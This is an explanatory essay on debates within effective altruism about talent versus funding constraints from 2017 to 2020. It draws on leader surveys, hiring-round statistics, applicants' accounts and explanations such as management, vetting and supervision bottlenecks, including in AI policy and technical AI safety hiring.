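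AGB believed that people in the movement usually assumed U was almost as large as V₂. AGB had found this credible two years earlier, but by late 2018 thought it more likely than not that the runner-up would be out of work for a significant period, or would keep an ordinary job and donate far less than the amounts leaders quoted. If there is a 50% chance of that, and the runner-up then donates $30,000 a year, U is $215,000 and the gain is $315,000. In a crowded job market the gain can be even smaller, because the runner-up may take the next job from someone else, who then displaces another applicant. AGB concluded that adding one more person to the pool for junior posts was worth only the difference in value between that person and the weakest applicant who would otherwise have found a place.

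Hurford agreed and thought the original argument about replaceability might be closer to the truth after all. AGB's view rested partly on private knowledge of who was failing to get junior jobs, which readers could not check. The argument is also weaker for senior and specialist posts, where there may be no suitable runner-up. It therefore does little to undermine the $2.5 million median for technical safety researchers unless many people could already do those jobs, which the survey did not cover.

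*Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a later post on the EA Forum, cited the "very high estimates for the value of their new hires" that leaders gave in surveys as one reason some people seemed unconcerned about replaceability. But the surveys had asked about recent recruits who had already proved themselves. The post argued that a job an average Princeton graduate could do would probably attract qualified applicants anyway, so most readers were unlikely to be the best candidate.

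### How small differences become large ones

80,000 Hours returned to the subject in May 2019. It argued for high values partly on the grounds that the best candidate may be worth far more than the runner-up. A worked example in its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* assumes that each new employee takes up 10% of a manager's time, and values that time at $100,000 a year.

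| Candidate | Output per year | Management time | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces 36% more than B but is worth five times as much after costs. C, who produces two-thirds as much as A, is not worth hiring. Differences in management costs can widen the gap further, because a trusted, independent employee may need far less supervision than a poor fit. If A needed only $20,000 of a manager's time, A's net value would be $130,000.

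The net values are very sensitive to the price of management. At $90,000 instead of $100,000, A is worth three times as much as B, and C becomes worth hiring. At $110,000, B is worth nothing. A leader who misjudges the value of their own time by 10% can therefore be wrong about whether hiring B is better than leaving the post empty.

The example shows how candidates with similar output can differ greatly in value, but its values are lower than those in the surveys. A is worth $150,000 over three years, a third of the 2018 median for junior hires. A would have to produce $250,000 a year to match that median of $450,000.

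To explain the higher values, 80,000 Hours used the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to its recommended charities. An employee who made those donations 2% more effective would add $2 million a year. Subtracting $1 million for management time and $100,000 for salary leaves $900,000 a year, or $2.7 million over three years, close to the 2018 median for senior staff. The calculation makes multi-million-dollar values plausible for GiveWell, but it relies on GiveWell's influence over other people's money. A technical AI safety research group doesn't direct donations on this scale, so a high value for its staff has to rest on a judgment about how much the research matters.

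80,000 Hours also argued that selective employers should expect large gaps between their best candidates. Among 100 people with normally distributed heights, the tallest exceeds the second tallest by about as much as the 36th tallest exceeds the 50th. Some productivity researchers have estimated that scientists' output differs by as much as a hundredfold. But an organisation benefits from such differences only if it can spot them in advance, and hindsight makes successful recruits look easier to identify than they were.

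### The warning and the proposed replacement

80,000 Hours offered four explanations for the high values in its May 2019 recap:

1. Leaders might simply be wrong.
2. Some recruits might be much more productive than others in the same post.
3. Organisations might find it easy to raise money.
4. Keeping a recruit might save the cost of another search.

It could not determine how much each contributed, but concluded that errors were probably raising the estimates. Most respondents had spent only a couple of minutes on the question. They could easily picture losing a particular colleague, but not all the ways they would adapt or the useful things they might do with the money. They also had reason to think well of their own recruits. Other errors could have lowered the estimates, since a leader might worry that a high figure would discourage donors, or forget that a junior employee may later manage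 others.

The fourth explanation probably accounts for only a modest part of the figures. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a search that uses a month of senior staff time worth $100,000. Avoiding such a search would add $100,000 to the value of an existing employee, which is 22% of the 2018 junior median and 3% of the senior one. Failed searches and unsuccessful recruits would add more. Todd had likewise said in October that he did not think hiring costs were the main reason for the high values.

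80,000 Hours still took the answers as evidence that leaders valued recent recruits very highly, plausibly more than a donation of at least $100,000 a year to the same organisation. But it told job seekers, donors and employers not to rely on the precise numbers. The figures were somewhat relevant to recent recruits who were considering leaving to earn money and donate it to their former employer, and less relevant to people choosing between joining an organisation and donating to it. It recommended that everyone else consider the organisation's impact and their own fit with the work. This advice was much more cautious than its 2017 report, which had said that such a job was likely to be the highest-impact option for readers who were a good fit.

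80,000 Hours drafted a different question for future surveys. In it, a leader is about to hire someone when a genie offers a choice between a new applicant and a sum of money for any organisations or people the leader names. The applicant is better than the next best candidate by the same percentage as the organisation's last recruit appeared to be during selection. The leader states the sum that would make the two options equally attractive.

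The draft question addresses several of the objections. It uses what the employer could see before making the offer, and it takes account of the runner-up. Money the organisation does not need can go elsewhere, so extra money cannot become almost worthless. Both options are gains, whereas the old question compared a loss with a gain, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily. But a busy manager would have to keep all of this in mind at once. 80,000 Hours had not yet tried the question on anyone, and admitted that a more complicated question might produce less reliable answers.

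In a comment on the October post, Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save proposed dropping such questions altogether. He suggested asking instead how hard each organisation found it to fill jobs, how its pay compared with the market, what it planned to offer future recruits, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. Leaders could answer these questions from records and decisions they had already made. Their answers would show whether an organisation had tried to solve a shortage by spending more, though they would not put a value on an employee.

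A later survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, did measure the gap between first and second choices. Leaders gave the sum that would make them as willing to hire their second choice as their first in a typical hiring round. The mean was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To leave the post empty, they would have needed an average of $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up was therefore worth only about a third as much as filling the post.

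These figures are means, and the comparable 2018 figures are $1.05 million and $7.4 million. Rethink Priorities warned that the earlier question was about losing an existing employee who then could not work for anyone for three years, and that it did not adjust for replaceability. The 2024 respondents came mostly from groups that build and support the movement, not from AI safety laboratories, and some again found the questions hard to understand. Their median value for hiring the runner-up for a junior post, compared with leaving it empty, was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be roughly the cost of making a hire. If so, an organisation could reasonably leave the post open rather than hire a capable second choice.

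## Hiring rounds and applicants' accounts

In 2018, leaders of EA organisations valued three years of a junior employee's work at a median of $450,000. That same year, hundreds of people applied unsuccessfully for junior posts at those organisations. The competition became widely known in February 2019 through the EA Forum post *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, in which someone writing as "EA applicant" described making 20 applications and receiving no offers.

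Most of the hiring figures from 2018 to 2020 come from EA organisations in general. The evidence on AI safety is limited to counts from two FHI programmes, which covered AI among other subjects, and a few applicants' accounts.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts. The posts were not in AI safety and involved work such as reviewing its past grants and examining how it chose causes. Muehlhauser, who managed the round after leaving MIRI, reviewed it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019).

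Candidates faced a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and the best then did a three-month trial at Open Philanthropy. It paid candidates for the tests and gave those in the trial a salary, health insurance and, if it did not hire them, three months' severance. One applicant said there were many hundreds of applications. More than 100 people had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. From the 58 who did best on the tests, Open Philanthropy invited 17 to a trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person who did so well on the tests that no trial was required.

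Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to assess people and put them to work was weak. Much of the work was new even to existing staff, so they had few training materials and no finished examples to show. In most cases the hiring committee could not tell whether someone would fit the job until about two months into the trial, and he doubted it could tell any sooner than four to six weeks. Yet the committee had turned away nearly all applicants on the basis of a résumé, an interview and at most a few days of written work.

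GiveWell had refined some of the tests over several years, and these gave fairly reliable results but did not closely resemble Open Philanthropy's work. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

A large number of applicants also didn't guarantee that the best people would apply. Of the 58 top performers, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from its efforts to contact strangers. For three of the five people eventually hired, Muehlhauser thought there was at least a one-in-four chance that they would not have applied without personal encouragement.

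### Other rounds

The Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin received 66 applications in two weeks for two jobs, operations analyst and research analyst. It tried out four people for a week, offered jobs to two and gave a third a longer trial. Two of the four had applied only after being persuaded to. The round took about 400 hours of staff time, or 200 for each job offer. The median candidate was a worse fit than the foundation had expected, but the best candidates were better.

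The blogger agent18 collected more figures in a follow-up essay, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*. The table combines some of these figures with the counts from Open Philanthropy, the Effective Altruism Foundation and FHI. It also includes a rate that Charity Science, a global health group, gave in reply to the "EA applicant" post.

| Round | Applications | Accepted | Share | AI safety? |
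|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy research analysts, 2018 | Many hundreds | 5 | Under 5% | No |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018 | 66 | 2 | 3% | No |
| Charity Science | No figure | No figure | 2.5% | No |
| Fish Welfare Initiative, 2019 | About 40 per post | 2 | 2.4% | No |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, 2019 | About 140 | 17 | 12% | No |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, 2020 | About 2,000 | 15–20 places | About 1% | No |
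| FHI research scholars, first cohort | About 150 | 9 | 6% | Partly |
| FHI research scholars, second cohort | About 250 | 10 | 4% | Partly |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% | 16 of 27 projects |

### AI safety posts

The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme trained people to work out which actions matter most for the long-term future, so AI was only one of its subjects. Its project manager wrote in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (rosehadshar, 2020) that it had taken on 19 scholars by August 2020.

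FHI's 2020 summer fellowship was more clearly connected to AI, but it lasted only six weeks. Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance and three on technical AI safety. A similar fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism had drawn about 90 applications for 11 places the year before. The organisers thought the number of strong applicants had grown roughly in line with the total.

There is much less evidence about hiring for permanent research posts. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* includes no hiring rounds from MIRI, and its author could not say how hard MIRI found it to recruit. Two people who commented on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described applying to AI safety groups, though mostly for junior or support roles.

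One commenter spent about 100 hours on seven applications in 2018 and received three offers, including a place on FHI's scholars programme. Open Philanthropy rejected them. They had spent 175 hours studying machine learning for OpenAI's fellows programme, but OpenAI took more than six months to turn them down, then encouraged them to try again. The other commenter applied for operations and communications jobs. After two interviews, Russell's centre at Berkeley offered them a post as a communications and executive assistant, for which they believed there were very few candidates. Competition evidently varied, even among employers that the same people might consider.

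### Employers with candidates to spare

Peter Hurford challenged the claim of a talent shortage in October 2018, in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' latest survey. He had found it easy to hire junior staff for Rethink Priorities, Rethink Charity and Charity Science, none of which was an AI safety organisation, and was turning down strong candidates for senior posts. He thought he might be less picky than other employers, but doubted that he attracted better applicants or had misjudged them.

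Todd replied that he saw large differences in the expected impact of potential recruits and was surprised that Hurford did not. He guessed that Hurford should be choosier. Hurford answered that he did see large differences, but that many candidates would still have contributed more than they cost. He had turned away a few who he thought would have done an enormous amount of good. Ten days later, Hurford wrote that a recent Rethink Priorities round had brought in far more high-quality applicants than he had hoped for, and that the organisation had to reject many of them even though it was growing as fast as it responsibly could.

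Todd's reply explains why an employer should try hard to get the best candidate, but the others may still be worth hiring. Suppose three candidates would produce $500,000, $200,000 and $100,000 of value after all costs, and the employer can afford only one post. As Todd said, losing the best candidate to another job would be expensive. But funding two more posts would add $300,000 of value, which supports Hurford's view that he needed money more than applicants.

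Hurford was less consistent about whether he also lacked managers. He listed management capacity among his main limits, then said four days later that it was not yet a limit but soon would be.

Jon Behar reported in December that The Life You Can Save, which promotes charities that help very poor people, had the same experience as Hurford. He called money "overwhelmingly the constraining factor" and was confident that more of it would attract high-quality candidates. His claim about candidates was a forecast, and it concerned a cause where 80,000 Hours already accepted that money was relatively scarce. Hurford also wondered whether his interest in a broader range of causes attracted different and stronger applicants. Their accounts are good evidence against a talent shortage across the whole movement, but little evidence about AI safety.

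### One applicant's year

"EA applicant" had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applicant estimated that the 20 applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, not counting time spent finding openings. Four employers paid for some of the application work. The hours listed in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* add up to 298, or about 15 per application.

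Of the 20 applications, the applicant abandoned three, one employer decided not to hire anybody, and another never replied. Employers rejected the other 15, five of them at what was, or seemed to be, the final stage. Employers who turned the applicant down that late usually said the application had met their standard but someone else's was better. If they meant it, they had more than enough suitable people for those particular jobs.

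All the positions were in long-term causes, movement building or related work such as grantmaking, and none was in technical AI safety research. The closest was a project management post with FHI's AI governance group. Two of the abandoned applications were also to groups that worked on AI. One was for chief operating officer at Ought, a research nonprofit, and the other was for project manager at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

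The applicant's main complaint was that people in the movement had discouraged other careers, including earning to give, by saying that long-term causes urgently needed people. After 20 applications, the message seemed to the applicant to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The applicant stressed that nobody had said this. But someone who had known how competitive the jobs were would have chosen applications more carefully and looked at other careers sooner.

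The applicant had expected to find a job easily, even after attending several of the movement's conferences, consulting dozens of people and reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice. Advisers also underestimated the competition. More than one seriously suggested applying to be chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy, a post that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's election campaign. The applicant estimated that about half the employers said they were surprised by how strong the applicants were.

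In the comments, Muehlhauser agreed that jobs at leading EA employers had become much harder to get in the previous couple of years. He said that many people in the movement, including him to some extent, had not realised this until very recently.

Other commenters had similar stories. A recent graduate of a leading university had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months and said the experience had worsened their depression and anxiety. The commenter who won a place at FHI said they could afford a long search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents. People without that security might never apply, so employers could miss good candidates.

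Some commenters thought the burden was less unusual. One said that people with science PhDs often spend months looking for work and may apply for more than 50 academic posts. Another found Open Philanthropy's process about as long as a hedge fund's, except that Open Philanthropy paid for the time. At Charity Science, 70% of applicants dropped out or failed within about five hours' work, and 5% reached its paid two-month trial.

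These accounts cannot show how common such searches were, because a post about rejection attracts replies from people who have also been rejected. The applicant acknowledged having sent a somewhat unusual number of applications. In October 2018, Hurford had said he would like to use the movement's 2019 survey to study unemployment and underemployment among its members.

### What a rejection rate leaves out

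Suppose N people apply for k posts, and a share q of them meet the employer's standard. If the employer hires suitable people until it runs out of either people or posts, the number of hires is

h = min(k, qN)

and the rejection rate is 1 − h/N. With 200 applicants and five hires, 97.5% of applicants fail. The employer may have had five posts and 60 suitable applicants, in which case it was short of posts. Or it may have had ten posts and five suitable applicants, in which case it was short of people.

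Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, went from a shortage of good candidates towards a shortage of funding in a year. In 2019 it turned away about 88% of applicants but filled only 17 of roughly 20 places, and it told agent18 that it would have taken more people if the candidates had been better. In 2020, with about 2,000 applications, it expected to find more suitable founders than it had seed grants for. The rejection rate rose to about 99%, but the rate alone would not have shown that the 2019 round was short of good candidates.

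Comparisons with other institutions do not help much either. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* compares the EA rates with Harvard's 5.2% acceptance rate and the 1.6% of start-ups accepted by the investment firm Y Combinator, but its author was unsure what they implied about the number of good candidates. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' November 2018 clarification, a commenter noted that Walmart in Washington, DC, accepted around 2.6% of applicants.

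Repeated applications also make a field look more crowded than it is. If 300 people each apply for ten of 30 posts, the average post attracts 100 applications and each application has a 1% chance of success. But if each post goes to a different person, 10% of the applicants find work. Adding up applications across employers therefore overstates the number of people looking for jobs, especially when some apply 20 times in a year.

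Even the number of suitable people depends on the employer's judgment. In a comment on the "EA applicant" post, Muehlhauser wrote that a high score on Open Philanthropy's third work test meant a decent chance that someone would fit. The committee often learned very little from a middling or low score, because people could do badly for many reasons. He thought the process probably rejected many people who would have done the job well, either immediately or after three months' training, but a looser standard would have let in many more people who were wrong for it.

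The Effective Altruism Foundation had similar trouble predicting performance. Among its research candidates, first-stage scores did not predict scores on the later work tests (the correlation was −0.06). The sample was very small and included only people who had passed the first stage, which tends to hide any relationship, but the foundation had still hoped for a slightly higher correlation.

Unfilled posts and the quality of the finalists are better evidence of a talent shortage than rejection rates. By that standard, Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities and the Effective Altruism Foundation had enough candidates for generalist work, or at least more than they could use at the time. But MIRI, which had ample money and was looking for researchers and engineers, added only two research staff in almost a year. Both findings could be correct, since a good generalist analyst usually cannot do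 mathematical research on AI.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours had begun to correct its message three months before the "EA applicant" post appeared, with a November 2018 clarification that addressed nine misconceptions. The clarification covered salaries, recent hires, acceptance rates and organisations short of neither people nor money. 80,000 Hours also said that causes lack people with specific skills, not talent in general, and that needs differ between causes and can change quickly. It added that donations usually still help where skills are scarce, and that many of the jobs to be filled are outside EA organisations.

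For AI, the clarification listed machine learning researchers, policy experts, and operations staff who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit of fewer than 50 people and who understood the long-term issues. It also listed researchers who could do "disentanglement research", which means turning vague questions about AI strategy into ones that other people can work on.

80,000 Hours gave job-seekers more cautious advice than before. It encouraged them to test their fit in ways that took little effort, such as talking to people in the field or submitting an application, but told them to keep a good backup plan and probably not to quit their jobs. It also suggested that employers publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires, and planned to replace the phrase "talent constraints" with statements about particular skills.

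When a reader of the "EA applicant" post complained about talent gaps, Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that this was partly 80,000 Hours' fault. The notices of April 2019 carried a similar warning. In May, 80,000 Hours said that fewer than 10% of applications succeeded, "sometimes well under", and that the 20 or so EA organisations opened only about 20 to 40 positions a year between them. It added that a single large consulting firm opened more, so nobody should plan a career around getting one of these positions. The figures were for EA organisations in general and did not cover all AI safety jobs at universities and companies.

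Naming specific skills made the claim easier to test, but not necessarily much narrower. agent18 observed that 80,000 Hours' articles named researchers, managers and operations staff as scarce, and asked who was left. Specific claims could also go out of date before someone acting on them had finished training. In March 2018, an 80,000 Hours article called operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, and leaders put it at the top of their needs that summer. About a year later, 80,000 Hours added a note saying the article was "somewhat out of date" because the job market had changed.

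## Rival explanations of why capable people could not get in

In 2018 and 2019 several EA organisations had money to spend but turned away good applicants. Neither a shortage of talent nor a shortage of funding describes that situation well, and people in the movement proposed other things that might be scarce. Most of their explanations concerned EA organisations and funders in general, but Carrick Flynn's account of AI policy research and several later comments on technical research were specifically about AI safety.

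### Limits on training and management

In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours partly attributed slow hiring to the few newcomers a small organisation can take in each year. The organisations in its surveys all had fewer than 30 staff. Each recruit adds working relationships that can go wrong, and 80,000 Hours wrote of "factorial growth" in possible sources of conflict. The number of pairs of colleagues, n(n − 1)/2 for a staff of n, grows more slowly than that, but it still roughly quadruples when the staff doubles, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 190 among 20.

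Training time adds a third limit to hiring, alongside the number of funded posts (k) and the number of suitable applicants (qN). If senior staff can spare T hours a year for training and each newcomer needs t hours, the number of hires is

h = min(k, qN, T/t)

Suppose an organisation can pay for ten new staff and has 60 suitable applicants, but its managers can spare only 1,200 hours and each new hire needs 400. It can hire only three people. Doubling its budget or its number of applicants would not change that, but freeing another 400 hours of managers' time would let it hire a fourth.

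A commenter on the 80,000 Hours post thought the usual vocabulary hid this possibility. People called organisations talent-constrained when they could not use the talent already available, though nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more money. The commenter suggested "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead. The capacity explanation contradicts the original claim for most applicants, because in the example above a 61st suitable applicant would add nothing unless they were better than the others or needed less training.

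If employers' capacity to absorb staff were the main limit, they would reject people they considered good enough, and hiring would rise when they gained managers rather than when they advertised more widely. Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy had reported rejections of this kind. The slow pace of hiring, about two people per organisation in a year, also fits this explanation, though very selective employers would hire just as slowly. The limit may have been temporary. In its November 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours said that organisations working on movement building and global catastrophic risks were becoming better able to absorb staff as they settled their plans and built management teams.

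Griffes (2019), in *Who in EA enjoys managing people?*, quoted a comment describing the movement as "starved on management capacity", with very little room to give people feedback. Peter Hurford answered "Me", as did another respondent, who added that many people outside the movement also enjoyed managing people. Employers could therefore have looked for managers there, although outsiders would have needed time to learn the subject.

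Raymond Arnold, who posted as Raemon, later distinguished management from mentorship, which people tended to conflate. A manager works out what an organisation needs to do and who should do it, while a mentor helps someone learn skills and plan a career. Raemon (2021), in *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, guessed that management was the movement's biggest bottleneck and mentorship a close second. The best mentors were already busy, and helping newcomers took time from their other valuable work. People with more free time knew less and could mislead those they advised. Mentorship capacity would therefore grow only as learners became mentors themselves.

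G Gordon Worley III replied that plenty of people mentored well when a programme matched them with someone, but stopped when the programme ended. If so, part of the shortage was in matchmaking, which is easier to provide than years of experience. Raemon agreed that making it easier to start mentoring relationships was an obvious improvement.

### Senior posts and junior posts

A comment of 14 October 2018 on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, apparently by Gregory Lewis, suggested how employers could value recruits highly while applicants could not find work. The commenter divided jobs at longtermist organisations into two classes and argued that the shortage was real for senior jobs, where organisations would take almost everyone who met the standard. But the standard was high even compared with other able people in the movement. A candidate might need to be ready to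 run a research group, manage an organisation's operations or contribute recognised expertise in a subject.

Junior jobs had broader requirements and usually involved close supervision. There would never be enough of them for all the talented candidates, because even a leader who did nothing but train junior staff could not manage dozens at a time. Leaders who thought the work was urgent would also prefer to spend much of their time doing it themselves.

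Senior recruits add little to existing managers' workload, and some take on part of it. In the formula above, they have a low t and may raise T. The seniority and capacity explanations therefore overlap considerably, because an organisation short of supervisors will seem to want experienced people but not beginners. The seniority explanation predicts, more specifically, that senior posts stay open while junior posts attract many applicants. The comment gave no figures on either.

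The comment also suggested why technical AI safety jobs might attract fewer applicants than generalist ones. Good generalist researchers may be as rare as good technical safety researchers, but many more people can tell that they are unsuited to technical work than to generalist work. The number of applicants therefore depends partly on how easily people can rule themselves out, so a job with fewer applicants does not necessarily require a rarer skill.

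To illustrate the harm, the commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that good people are in demand, leaves a promising career and becomes a "perennial applicant". The commenter proposed that employers publish exact descriptions of the people they would always hire, and the ratio of applicants to places for all other jobs. MIRI's page for research fellows already did much of this well. The commenter added that people could learn many senior skills outside the movement, in graduate school or ordinary management jobs.

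### Delegation and personal connections

In *What to do with people?* (2019), Jan Kulveit of FHI attributed the crowding to how people in the movement chose their work. He described several hundred members with similar degrees and analytical skills and a shared concern for the long-term future. Each looked for the single best option, so they all applied for the same research analyst job at Open Philanthropy. Meanwhile, organisations struggled to fill specialised roles and much useful work went undone. He estimated that applicants for some jobs collectively spent years of work competing.

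He proposed that the movement divide large problems among more people, an arrangement he called a "hierarchical networked structure". One central team would struggle to coordinate 200 local groups, for example, but it could work with 5 to 25 regional coordinators, each responsible for 8 to 40 groups. His AI example was the Center for the Governance of AI, a group within FHI whose research agenda covered more than its core researchers could handle. It could encourage affiliates, or participants in the AI Safety Camp training programme, to take on the less urgent questions.

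Hurford objected that earning to give could already use almost any number of people. Kulveit asked him how much additional effective work he would expect to see if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. Kulveit did not think more funding was worthless, but he thought the movement lacked structure and connections more than it lacked money.

Delegation also takes senior time, which was already scarce, because someone has to define each part of the problem and judge the results. Kulveit accepted that some important tasks might not divide this way, but he thought many practical ones did. He also doubted that the skills to build such structures were rare, since newer members seemed no less competent than the people who had built the existing organisations.

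Arnold put more weight on whom people knew. In *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, written in early 2019, he argued that new projects often have neither the money nor the time for a proper hiring round, so the founders work with people they already know. Most new projects need a website, someone to run operations and someone to deal with taxes, so a typical member of the movement could be useful to one, but the difficulty was hearing about it while it was forming.

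Arnold's evidence was the team behind LessWrong, which had two people when he joined and five by 2019. He put its members somewhere between the 60th and 90th percentile for overall competence, not the 99th. He thought they stood out because they were competent working adults who also knew the movement's ideas and people well. This evidence covers only one organisation, judged by one of its own staff. Open Philanthropy found its best candidates through existing networks, which also suggests that connections mattered, at least for learning about openings. But Arnold did not think connections could get jobs for thousands of people, because he guessed that only 5 to 30 organisations were hiring and that together they took on 5 to 100 people a year.

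The blog post *The career and the community* (2019) argued that social dynamics within the EA movement pushed new graduates towards EA organisations when careers elsewhere might have served them better, though its author warned that it contained many unsubstantiated claims. On this account, the number of disappointed applicants depends partly on where the movement encouraged them to apply.

### Too few people to judge projects

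In March 2019, an anonymous post on the EA Forum shifted the discussion from jobs to grants. *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people looking for work, but too few people to decide which young organisations deserved funding. The author estimated that 10 to 20 such organisations would gladly use the money to hire these people, and knew at least five of the founders personally.

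Grantmakers might instead have examined the projects and found them too weak. The author thought both explanations were partly true but described two cases where evaluation seemed to have failed. One grantmaker told a start-up that it lacked the expertise to assess projects on existential risk and relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, postponed it to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point said it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

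Delays and referrals like these would be expected from overstretched evaluators, whereas high standards alone would produce prompt rejections. But there were only two cases, and the author had an interest in the matter, having stayed anonymous to avoid harming projects that might need money from the same funders.

A commenter made a more useful comparison, between two of the EA Funds before and after their management changed. These funds, which pool donations and distribute them as grants, had begun to support less established groups after the change. The commenter suspected that the earlier, safer choices mostly reflected one manager's lack of time. The new managers may also have had different tastes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more evaluators.

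Grantmakers who replied accepted only part of the diagnosis. Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supported movement building, not AI safety research. The fund's first open application round had just drawn significantly fewer applications than expected, and the fund could have spent more time on vetting. It financed about a quarter of the applications. She was reasonably confident that about half fell below the standard, and she often investigated the remaining borderline quarter without changing her mind. She concluded that her field needed mentoring and active searching for projects. A year later she said this was still true and that the fund received only about 12 applications per round. She said other fields were different, so her reply does not settle the question for AI safety.

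Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the post pointed in roughly the right direction. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easier grants, and the rest took more work. Sometimes she did not know the people or found the case confusing. Often the applicant had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project or find a team. She suspected that lowering the standard would do harm, though she could not easily explain why. She wanted the movement to develop more experienced grantmakers and mentors for new projects.

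Kulveit replied that hiring more grantmakers would help less than people expected. To judge a movement-building start-up that also worked on AI alignment, a grantmaker would need to consult experts on both, and the few people whose opinion was decisive were very busy. Another commenter disagreed, noting that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the industries they finance and rely on signs such as the strength of the founding team. The comparison works better for a training programme than for AI safety research. A venture capitalist eventually learns from sales whether an investment succeeded, but donors to MIRI had struggled to judge its research even after it was published.

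### Unclear questions in AI policy

The most detailed explanation for AI safety came well before the public complaints about hiring. Carrick Flynn wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* in September 2017, when he managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year. He argued that most able people who wanted to join the field could not yet contribute directly, because nobody knew precisely what they should do.

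Flynn used "AI strategy" to mean the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its main questions were vague and tangled together. His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of asking what the plausible ways are in which AI might develop and how their policy implications differ. The field first needed what Flynn called disentanglement research, to make such questions clear enough for ordinary specialists to study. Answers would then support concrete proposals, which would create work for lobbyists, officials and others skilled in putting policy into practice.

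Few people could do disentanglement research. Flynn had tried and failed, and he knew no way to predict who could do it except by whether they had done it before. He thought it unwise to campaign for or against measures such as a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents until someone made progress in this research, since a bad law is hard to reverse. He considered only three or four recommendations to governments safe to make, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

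Flynn named institutional capacity as a smaller bottleneck that made the main one worse. FHI alone needed to fill four operations posts within a few months. One reviewer of his draft said the problem was circular, because the field needed new institutions to house strategy research but could not design them until researchers had answered more of the basic questions. Flynn told everyone else to build their skills and seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government, because the field might one day need many of them at short notice.

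For one rare skill, his account fits Todd's definition of a talent constraint, because he thought a single advance could create work for dozens or hundreds of others. It implied no immediate shortage of most other people interested in AI policy. If he was right, openings should multiply once researchers publish clearer agendas. Nearly half the places on FHI's 2020 summer fellowship did go to AI governance, but interest in the subject had also grown by then.

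Some of Flynn's reviewers doubted that disentanglement was so central, and they disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much the answers would help. A commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* challenged the advice to wait, arguing that China had published a national AI strategy, think tanks in Washington were hiring, and anyone who held back would leave others to shape policy and gain the influence of being early. If the commenter was right, policy specialists were idle partly because the field's leaders preferred caution, and not only for lack of useful work.

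The essay now carries a note saying Flynn no longer endorses it, but his diagnosis lasted for some years. A 2021 career profile, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, still said the field had not formalised its key questions and needed disentanglement research.

### Supervision in technical research

Technical AI safety had clearer problems to work on, and comments about its bottlenecks more often mention supervisors. The best examples date from after 2020, so they are weak evidence about the years when Todd's claim was most popular. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* describes many potential junior researchers, several programmes to train them, and growing funding still concentrated in a handful of institutions. It argues that the field lacked senior researchers and asks how to interest more established academics.

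*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* (2026) traces the problem to a limit on supervision. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little guidance, usually those who are already senior. Junior researchers then struggle to get the experience they would need to supervise others, so the shortage of supervisors can persist.

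A researcher can supervise more people when someone else handles the work that does not require expertise. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes a programme in which Evan Hubinger of MIRI mentored 14 people, more than he could have managed alone, because an outside group, SERI, handled the interviews and logistics. In the first stage, he spoke to each participant for half an hour a week. This still took seven hours of his week, so his time continued to limit how many people he could mentor.

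### Todd's revision in 2020

By November 2020, Todd had included several of these explanations in his own account. In the conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, he described three stages in the movement's history. Around 2012 it lacked money, and an extra $100,000 would have paid four salaries at 80,000 Hours. When large donors arrived, it became short of talent in general, and by 2020 he thought it was short of specialists and organisational capacity. He thought it might next lack coordination or return to an earlier stage.

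He attributed the latest change partly to growth. He guessed that the number of committed members had risen by about 30% a year, nearly tripling in four years, while the money had grown more slowly. This had reduced the funding overhang, the money that existing people and projects could not spend well. Some overhang remained, and funders would probably still have seriously considered a founder with a convincing plan to spend $10 million. Abundant money also raised the value of people who could put it to use, such as grantmakers, managers and entrepreneurs. Koehler remarked that having too few grantmakers "mimics a shortage of funds", since projects go without money that donors are willing to give.

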